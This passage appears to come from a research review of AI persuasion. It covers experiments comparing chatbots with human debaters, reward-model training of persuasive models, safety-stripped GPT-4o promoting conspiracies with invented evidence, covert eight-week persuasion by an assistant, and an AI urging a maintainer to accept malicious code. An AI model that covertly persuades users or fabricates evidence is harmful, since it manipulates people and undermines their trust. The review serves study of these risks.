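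Selection and training clearly helped, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as random laypeople did. But AI shifted attitudes by nearly 13 points. It led on all ten issues, and no individual human persuader's estimated effect was higher than AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of people.

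The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 accepted. Over two four-hour sessions, they could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages 19 per cent longer and made more factual claims. They shifted attitudes by 9.7 points, the most of any human group, but the improvement of about 1 point was within the margin of error. They trailed the AI conversations in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 after it.

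What did close the gap was slowing the AI down. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In one version, the researchers delayed the AI's replies and told it to keep them short. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so each day they recalculated the target:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of conversations already finished and M is the model's average so far. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 57 over the first half of the conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words. The difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

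The tie suggests that AI's advantage in these conversations came from how much it could write, and that its arguments were no better, word for word, than a good debater's. The platform may have exaggerated that advantage. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real sales or campaign office could let its staff paste in prepared answers, like those in Patterson's Book of Arguments. The experiments show that AI beats skilled individuals, but they didn't test it against a well-equipped organisation.

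### The number of claims

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the slowed version about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in attitude shift. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in attitude shift between AI and human persuaders.

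Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, its ratings for making strong arguments and teaching people something fell by almost 12 points out of 100, while its ratings for being enjoyable and understanding fell about half as much. Listeners also found the slowed version more human, but this did not make up for the loss.

But claim density can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54 per cent increase, which implies they went from about 3 claims to fewer than 5. They still tied with a slowed AI that made 12, so good debaters may be somewhat more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims. The researchers also changed the speed and length of the AI's messages along with the number of claims. A listener who gets 294 words at once has less opportunity to think of objections than one who waits a minute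 and a half for two sentences.

The 2025 experiments provide better evidence of cause, because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the models' instructions at random. They compared eight strategies:

- Models that simply had to be as persuasive as possible shifted attitudes by 8.3 points.
- An instruction to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, the best result.
- Moral reframing, which argues for a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging.

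Across the eight strategies, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

The most persuasive chatbots gave people many reasons, whereas Bernays relied on hidden motives and on symbols such as the torch. Ivy Lee, who supplied large numbers of favourable facts, is a closer predecessor. Bernays may still have been right about his own medium, because a newspaper reader who glances at a photograph for a few seconds won't take in 37 claims but may remember the torch. Bernays also usually wanted people to buy or do something, and facts seem to matter less for that than for changing opinions.

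### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims in the 2025 conversations as more accurate than not. But accuracy usually fell as the number of claims per conversation rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of well-known facts and start inventing claims.

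The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted attitude shifts better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied, with a correlation of 0.05.

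If listeners can't tell whether a claim is true, a persuader who cares only about results has little reason to check facts, and the model's accuracy depends largely on whoever builds or instructs it. Fact-checkers might hold a campaign accountable for publishing a false advertisement, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations to do the same for a chatbot.

### Training a model to persuade

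Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which made the models more accurate but no more persuasive.

A reward model worked better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would move the listener most. This is close to Claude Hopkins's method of choosing advertisements by their results, but the selection happens within a single conversation, before the listener sees the reply. The reward model added 2.3 points to an average shift of 7.3 for open models. It added only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies at each turn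 were too similar.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training. Nobody outside the company knows which change caused the difference. The newer version also made considerably more false claims.

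A reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Groups that could never build a leading model could therefore still train a smaller one to persuade. They would need thousands of conversations with opinions recorded before and after, which are expensive to collect. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, doesn't allow the team to share most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

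For the models of early 2025, the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and personalisation shifted people by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, newer models that were instructed to use information but had no special training shifted people by nearly 13 points on average, so a newer model with a reward model might be more persuasive still.

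### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

On most political questions, a persuader can argue either side using only true facts. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories that are still developing.

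Conversational AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to a model that argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safety training the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. It complied with 97 per cent of the requests to promote a theory, so its safety training had hardly any effect here.

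One participant was 49 per cent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave invented evidence for the claim, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after the researchers had the model correct its false claims. Corrections generally worked well, leaving people who had talked to the model without safety training about 6 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But the researchers corrected participants immediately and told them they had been misled, and few victims of a real campaign would get such a correction.

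Truth had some advantage. Arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent for arguments in favour. When participants wrote a mock social media post afterwards, the debunking conversations made their posts considerably more accurate, while the promoting ones had little effect. Perhaps people are more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately find plausible, as Mercier's account of the Orléans rumour suggests.

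An instruction to use only accurate arguments made a much bigger difference. It cut the effect of promoting a theory to 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. This seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication doesn't help in political arguments. The difference is probably in how many true facts a model can use. It can find dozens in favour of building more houses, but very few in favour of the claim that aircraft trails control behaviour, so it has less to say for that claim if it can't invent evidence. Promotion still had an effect of 4.6 points under this instruction, which shows that mostly accurate claims can support a false conclusion.

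A customer who wants to spread a conspiracy theory won't add such an instruction, so this safeguard depends on developers. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, refused almost every request to promote a theory. Anyone able to download an open model and remove its safety training can avoid such refusals.

### Voters in three countries

Voters who already know the candidates are much harder to persuade. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbot shifted support by about 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the largest American shift, 3.9 points, was among likely Trump voters who talked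 to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. That is around three times the 1.2-point shift for television advertisements in 2016, though the conversation took far more of the voter's time than a thirty-second advertisement.

The team repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where supporters of rival parties moved by roughly 10 points. Views on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also shifted by at least 10 points. Doorstep canvassing shows a similar pattern, moving votes on ballot measures but hardly any in American general elections. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new.

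Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about a candidate's personality, and specific evidence worked better than emotional appeals or direct requests for a vote. Because the models mostly chose their own methods, this comparison is weaker evidence than one in which researchers assigned the methods at random. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to be truthful.

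Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). Their support shifted despite the warning, but it was measured on a scale, and these figures don't show how anyone voted.

### Buying a book

Commercial choices can be easier to influence than votes. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

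When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people picked one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them, the figure was 61.2 per cent. Taking the neutral chatbot as the comparison, the persuasion rate is:

(61.2 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 47 per cent

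Nearly half the people who would otherwise have chosen another book changed their choice, a higher rate than for any of the broadcasts, doorstep visits or catalogues that DellaVigna and Gentzkow surveyed. Fewer than one in four said they had noticed any bias. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share only to 55.5 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intentions was less persuasive, at 40.7 per cent, but even fewer people noticed any bias.

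Most participants cared little about their choice, however. When offered a dollar instead, only 30 to 39 per cent kept their book, and persuasion did not reliably change that share. The chatbot could influence which of many acceptable books someone took, but there was no sign that it made people want a book more. That influence may be enough to help a bookshop that earns a higher margin on some titles, but it is poor evidence about whether a chatbot could sell someone a car they hadn't planned to buy.

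### Petitions and donations

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, which takes more effort than changing a rating on an opinion scale. Participants could sign a real petition, for instance on voting reform or the treatment of pigs, by giving their name and email address to the organisation behind it. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in an experiment with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in a second with 9,950.

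The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but the worst for getting them to sign, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could combine all the strategies added 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

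Across fifteen versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between its effect on opinion and its effect on signing was 0.05, and across eight in the second it was 0.18. Neither differs reliably from zero, but with so few versions the true correlation could easily be moderate in either direction. For the first experiment, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies in the second experiment all raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation in signing to correlate with opinion change. The results do show that ranking chatbots by how much they shift attitudes is a poor guide to which will get people to act.

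Hackenburg and colleagues measured charitable donations in the last of their experiments comparing AI with human experts. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and they were again paid £140 an hour. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

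The AI's 14.7 pence lead is large, and the money was real. But canvassers usually work face to face, where they can see whether someone is about to walk away, and here they had to type. Participants had also just received the pound, which is easier to part with than money from their own wallet.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the same researchers contacted their participants again. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the statements again five to ten months after the conversation. The shift from AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the shift from human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that chance could explain. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, those who had talked to AI gave no more to Save the Children than others did.

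A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small for a 15-minute conversation with a selected volunteer. Because the effect lasted, it is less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers, since few people would remember months later which answer they were supposed to give. Its persistence also counts against the idea that people agreed with AI because they had no time to think. That sort of agreement should fade faster than agreement with a slower human partner, but AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did.

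Most of the loss in AI's persuasive effect probably comes early. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin's team found that about a third remained among their American voters. If an effect shrank by 60 per cent every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months, yet about 15 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The experiments used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would add to that part or only restore what had faded.

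The 2024 work on conspiracy theories is an exception, because the reduction in belief had not faded after two months. Believers may have had few reasons to return to a theory once the AI had answered their particular evidence, whereas news and friends keep reinforcing people's opinions on taxes or immigration.

### Paid volunteers, strangers and small stakes

All these participants had signed up for a study, and in most cases the researchers paid them to talk. In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven. Those who kept talking may have been unusually open to arguments, or they may have been bored. AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups that the researchers compared by age, politics and other characteristics, but no such comparison includes people who never sign up for studies.

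The conversations also took place entirely in text, which suits a program that writes 294 words in a second. In speech, AI would lose much of its advantage in volume because listeners can't take in words much faster than a person can say them, although it still wouldn't run out of facts. A canvasser at the door can also use tone of voice and a friendly face, but how much these help is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent experiments that found political messages on video only slightly more persuasive than text.

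The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their listeners. Much of the persuasion that matters comes from people like a doctor, a colleague or a sister, and none of the experiments compared AI with someone the listener had trusted for years. The experiments also didn't include anyone arguing the other side. A voter who hears from both parties' chatbots might end up with the view they started with, or might believe whichever chatbot made more claims.

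The decisions in these experiments were small, involving a pound, a petition or a book that most people would have swapped for a dollar. People usually take longer over larger decisions, which gives them time to ask someone else.

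## Reach and attention outside the laboratory

Every participant in the experiments on conversational AI had agreed in advance to have a conversation, but a voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign can delete it unread. AI's effect on the public as a whole therefore depends on how many people pay attention to it, as well as on how much it persuades those who do.

### Reach, shift and persistence

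The total effect of a campaign on its intended audience is roughly:

total effect = reach × shift per person × persistence

Reach is the share of the intended audience that receives a message and pays attention to it. Shift is the average change in attitude among those people, and persistence is the fraction of that change remaining when it matters, such as on election day.

Suppose a campaign texts every voter in a district and 1.7 per cent reply, the rate one American campaign reported in 2026 (Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). If each person who replies moves by 12.9 points, as participants did straight after talking to AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average over everyone texted is 0.017 × 12.9, or 0.22 points. Some months later, when only 1.9 of the 12.9 points remain, the average is 0.03 points. Suppose instead that half the public sees a broadcast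 that moves viewers by only 0.5 points. The immediate average is 0.25 points, slightly more than for the texts, although each person who replied to a text moved about 26 times as far as each viewer. The effect of the broadcast would also fade.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of the texts, because people who reply may already agree with the sender or may only want an argument. The 12.9-point figure also comes from statements about policy, whereas American voters moved only 2 to 3 points when a chatbot argued for a presidential candidate. With a 3-point shift, the average across everyone texted would be 0.05 points.

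Doubling any of the three factors doubles the total, but some have more room to grow than others. Someone who starts in the middle of a 100-point scale can move by at most 50 points, about four times 12.9 points. Reach could rise almost sixtyfold from 1.7 per cent. A campaign with a moderately persuasive chatbot would therefore gain more from finding people willing to talk than from making the chatbot more persuasive. Bernays reached people through newspapers, which covered his events as news.

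Costs follow the same pattern. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning, counting both steps of persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Running the model can account for very little of the chatbot's cost. At about 12 cents a conversation, even a chatbot that persuaded only one voter in ten would use $1.20 of computing per persuaded voter. Most of the money must go on getting people into the conversation, which AI doesn't make much cheaper.

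### Eight weeks of covert argument

Assistants such as ChatGPT don't have to chase people, since their users start the conversations. In November 2026 a field experiment tested what happens when an assistant of this kind quietly takes a side. It appears in Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, and its 3,160 participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups:

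- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it, without disclosing that it was doing so.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, or about 1 and 11 points on a 100-point scale if answers have a standard deviation of 30 points.

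The 11 points are close to what survey experiments have found, so these participants were about as persuadable as survey participants when a chatbot argued with them directly. But people seldom have such conversations unless they sign up for them. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

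This is the best evidence so far about AI persuasion in ordinary use, but the effect may have been small either because covert arguments are weak or because the policy hardly ever came up. Most people have little reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot while planning meals or fixing a spreadsheet. Covert arguments could have more effect on a subject that people raise often, such as their health. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade.

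The covert effect could also be somewhat larger or smaller than 0.034. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups is √(2/1,050), or about 0.044 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's original opinions would reduce the standard error. Without that adjustment, the data would be compatible with both no effect and an effect of about 0.12, a third of the open conversation's effect.

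Eight months earlier, Kalla had co-written a paper with a more alarming result, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). In survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from four companies, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The two papers are compatible, because the earlier paper measured how far AI moves people who are listening, and the later one measured what happens when AI has to wait for a chance to persuade them.

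### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House of Representatives in strongly Republican West Virginia, used them even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that he did so because he wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening to them.

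Campaigns give such a chatbot approved material and instructions on how to engage voters, much as the federal government supplied the Four Minute Men with bulletins. The chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day and records what voters care about. Some campaigns also use it to try to change voters' minds.

In the campaign with the 1.7 per cent reply rate, 10 to 20 per cent of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is only two or three of every thousand voters texted. An hour is a long time to spend with a campaign, although someone who answers texts between other tasks may not have given it an hour's attention. These figures come from one campaign and can't show whether AI put people off, because people ignore most campaign texts whoever writes them. To test that, the campaign would have had to send some voters the same texts from a volunteer.

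A second figure of the same order comes second-hand, from Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a feature that the journal Science ran in August 2026. By its account, only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9 per cent) were willing to talk about politics with an AI. That rate would cut the average effect in the illustration from 0.22 points to 0.12.

### Whether the election result tells us anything

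According to Tadepalli, campaigns also spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that spending. The Republicans lost badly, and Tadepalli infers that the advertisements didn't persuade voters. If they had, he argues, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

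This is weak evidence about the advertisements' effect. The Republicans might have lost by more without them, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections regardless of its advertising. Spending on AI-made advertisements was also only a small part of the billions that campaigns spend on advertising, so even a good return on it could easily fail to show in the national result.

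The polls don't help much either. If an advertisement wins over a voter in September, the October polls will already reflect the change, so persuasion can make a party beat its polls only if it happens in the last few days. Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as which party's supporters answer the phone. A polling error of four points would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point in either direction. The election result does count against the idea that AI-made advertisements moved voters by ten points or more, because an effect that large would be difficult to hide.

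Another problem with treating these advertisements as a test of persuasive AI is that viewers can't ask a video questions. An AI-made advertisement is therefore an ordinary advertisement that cost less to make. Television advertisements in 2016 hardly moved voting intentions, and there was little reason to expect more from these. Campaigns admitted that the AI-made ones weren't very effective. Their admission is better evidence than the polls, because people who work in persuasion tend to exaggerate what they can do.

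A campaign could settle the question fairly cheaply by randomly choosing which districts get the advertisements or which voters get the texts, then comparing the votes or surveying both groups on their views.

### Campaigning to the chatbots

Some campaigns tried to influence what the chatbots voters use said about them. Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people on the left to stand for office, built a system called CampSight to track what chatbots say about a candidate, which in some cases was almost nothing. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district who found that chatbots seemed not to recognise the office he was running for. He created a profile on Ballotpedia, an election website, and got his opponents listed there too, so that the site would include the race.

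A consultant told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use to train AI models. This work resembles older press relations. A voter who asks a chatbot about a local race is already attentive and may take the answer as neutral, just as readers took Bernays's staged events for news.

Influence of this kind seems most likely in contests that few people know about. A voter who has never heard of the transit board may rely on two sentences from a chatbot, though they would hardly change his view of the president. Jordan Haines of Run for Something believes that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. But he has a stake in this claim, because his organisation built the tracking system. Filling a gap on Ballotpedia also doesn't show that a candidate could replace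 criticism with praise. Nobody has measured how many votes such efforts change.

### Influence operations and their readers

Governments were running covert campaigns abroad long before AI existed. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations and rated how far each had spread on a six-point scale. None scored above 2, which meant, as Tadepalli explains, that none had gained much of a real audience. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

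These operations no longer had trouble producing content. A model can write thousands of posts in many languages, but readers have no more time than before, and an unknown account competes with everything else they could look at. The reach term in the formula was close to zero, so it hardly mattered how persuasive the posts were.

OpenAI's reports are a biased sample, though, because they cover only the operations the company found, and clumsy operations are easier to find than good ones. OpenAI has no record of operations that run on downloaded open models. The first report is also more than two years old and concerns much weaker models. It shows that cheap text was not enough to attract an audience in 2024, but it is less informative about the best operations of 2026.

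Tadepalli also discusses hundreds of fake accounts, found by a watchdog group called the Midas Project, that argued the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that a nameless account has ever changed anyone's mind about export controls. He may be right, but a few hundred accounts can also make a position look more popular than it is, and that could have been their purpose. Readers who aren't persuaded by any of the posts may still come away with a wrong idea of what other people think.

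A covert campaign sometimes needs to reach only one person. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists recent reports of AI being used for influence. In one, people with links to governments used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Recruiters read applications as part of their job, so the applicants didn't have to win their attention. In a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, an AI model tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers are also used to reading messages from strangers. The formula for total effect is a poor guide to cases like these, because the harm could be serious even though the average shift across the public would be zero.

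The institute notes that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. Its list also includes extremist groups that used AI to recruit on a larger scale, but a group can send far more messages without gaining many members.

### Voters' dislike of AI outreach

Voters who notice a campaign's message may still resent getting it from a machine. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each read about a campaign that wanted to contact them on a political issue they considered highly important. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact was meant to inform or persuade, and whether it came from a person or an AI chatbot.

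People judged openly persuasive contact less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also expected less good to come of it, were keener to avoid the campaign in future and trusted the organisation behind it less. People in both countries had the same five objections to AI. A campaign that uses a chatbot may therefore lose some goodwill among people who only hear about the chatbot on the news.

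The exception was willingness to take part, the outcome that matters most for reach, which AI did not consistently reduce. Perhaps few people want to discuss politics with any campaign, human or not, so willingness had little room to fall. Participants also judged a description instead of a real text message, and what people say they would do only roughly predicts whether they reply.

This dislike also gives campaigns a reason to hide the AI or its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with British participants, found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. A campaign that discloses both therefore irritates voters and weakens its chatbot's effect, but one that hides the AI risks a worse reaction if a journalist finds out.

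### The dispute over laboratory results

Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered for a long, information-dense conversation, whereas a canvasser has to get someone's attention before they close the door. Participants' willingness to join also suggests to him that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. They also treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

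An experiment supports the point about trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 tried to persuade Americans of views that most academic economists share, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that texts on behalf of a candidate is obviously biased, so most recipients will probably discount some of what it tells them.

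*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives a similar but more hesitant assessment. Linch's best guess is that today's AI is more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional persuader. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters would suggest a higher estimate, but Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and changing what a whole society regards as common knowledge. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of how little AI persuasion has achieved in the world than to a small number of contrived experiments.

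That impression is difficult to check because persuasion that works well may go unnoticed, and the absence of visible effects could reflect low reach as easily as low skill. Linch's definition counts reaching people as part of the skill, so part of the disagreement is about what to call persuasion. People who want to know whether AI will swing an election need this broad definition, while those worried about what happens once someone is already talking to a chatbot need a narrower one that excludes reach.

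Linch also points to evidence that experiments can understate what AI can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments in the style of r/changemyview, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. The Zurich researchers' covert accounts on the forum ranked at about the 98th percentile of its users. Linch thinks the deceptive study is the more realistic test, because people who use AI for serious harm won't follow research ethics either. The two percentiles aren't really comparable, since one ranks arguments by contractors' ratings and the other ranks users by the deltas they earned. The forum also gave the accounts an attentive audience, which most persuaders have to work to get.

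Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but thinks that persuading a willing listener is the easy part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including good uses such as helping people quit smoking.

The field experiment supports all three writers. The evidence from the midterms adds less support because no campaign ran a comparison. But the three writers mainly discuss AI that belongs to someone seeking an audience, such as a campaign or a foreign government, whereas the companies that run popular chatbots already have one.

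### Time with a trusted AI

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasive AI could have a large effect without being more skilful than people. She started from the same evidence for scepticism as later writers, noting that canvassing seems to have very small effects and that only about 5 per cent of Americans changed the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. She also thought evolution would have made people hard to manipulate in short conversations with strangers they have no reason to trust.

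She argued that mass persuasion has always lacked time with each person. A campaign can't spend hundreds of hours talking with each voter, but a husband or wife can, and probably has much more influence. An AI that somebody talked to every day might have about as much effect as a charismatic and opinionated spouse. She described two forms it could take. A companion would form an emotional bond with its user over some months. An assistant would earn trust by being right about everyday matters the user could check, until the user relied on it for matters they couldn't check and let it choose which news they saw.

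Barnes pointed out that a persuader doesn't have to convince people permanently if they come back before the effect wears off. A chatbot whose effect shrinks by more than half in a month is a poor tool for a campaign that gets only one conversation with each person, but the fading matters much less for a companion chatbot that can return to the subject the next day.

Barnes estimated a 30 per cent chance that each of these two forms would become technically possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15 per cent to a stronger form, where people who talked to the AI, despite a warning that it might lie, would have about an even chance of trusting it more than other sources for the next few days. She called these numbers "very made-up".

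The covert experiment comes closest to testing her idea, and it gives the idea little support. Eight weeks is long enough to come to rely on an assistant, yet participants' opinions barely changed. But they hadn't chosen the chatbot as a friend, and it argued only when one policy came up. It never raised the subject itself, as a spouse would. The experiment suggests that the time people spend discussing a subject with an AI matters more than the total time they spend with it.

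Small effects could still add up across a large audience. Suppose a third of the electorate regularly used one company's assistant, and it moved them by 1 point, about the size of the covert effect in the experiment. The average shift across the whole electorate would be 0.33 points, more than the 0.22 points from texting everyone and having 1.7 per cent reply. Huxiu similarly argues that a single entry point for search, shopping and political information would have great power even if each conversation had only a small effect. But the true effect could be zero. A company that tried this would also be relying on every engineer who knew about it to keep quiet.

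### Assistants and companions in 2026

So far, there is no sign that the main assistants push all their users towards one political side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek with 7,500 conversations designed to resemble ordinary use. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change and Nazism, with pineapple on pizza as a harmless comparison. The systems often refused or held back on contentious topics, but tended to accommodate the user on pizza.

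Where the audit did find political bias, it depended on who was asking. Whether a user got agreement, argument or silence also depended on the system, and users cannot see this for themselves. Newspaper readers can compare what they read, but two users of the same assistant may never learn that it gave them different answers. If an assistant moves left-leaning users to the left and right-leaning users to the right, the public could become more polarized while the average shift stays close to zero, and a survey that reported only the average would miss the change.

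Companion apps hold attention even more reliably, because their users come for conversation. In the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots, people's attachment grew over four weeks even as their enjoyment declined. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing feelings with an AI made people significantly more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, even if they had not chosen the AI the first time. But they made that next choice straight after the conversation, so the preference may have been temporary.

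People who habitually confide in an AI give it more reach on personal matters, where they ask for advice and may have nobody else to consult. There is no good evidence yet that anyone has used AI companions to change political opinions on a large scale. Companion operators have more reason to use their customers' attention to sell subscriptions, since an unwelcome political opinion could drive a paying customer away.

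### Advertisements inside chatbots

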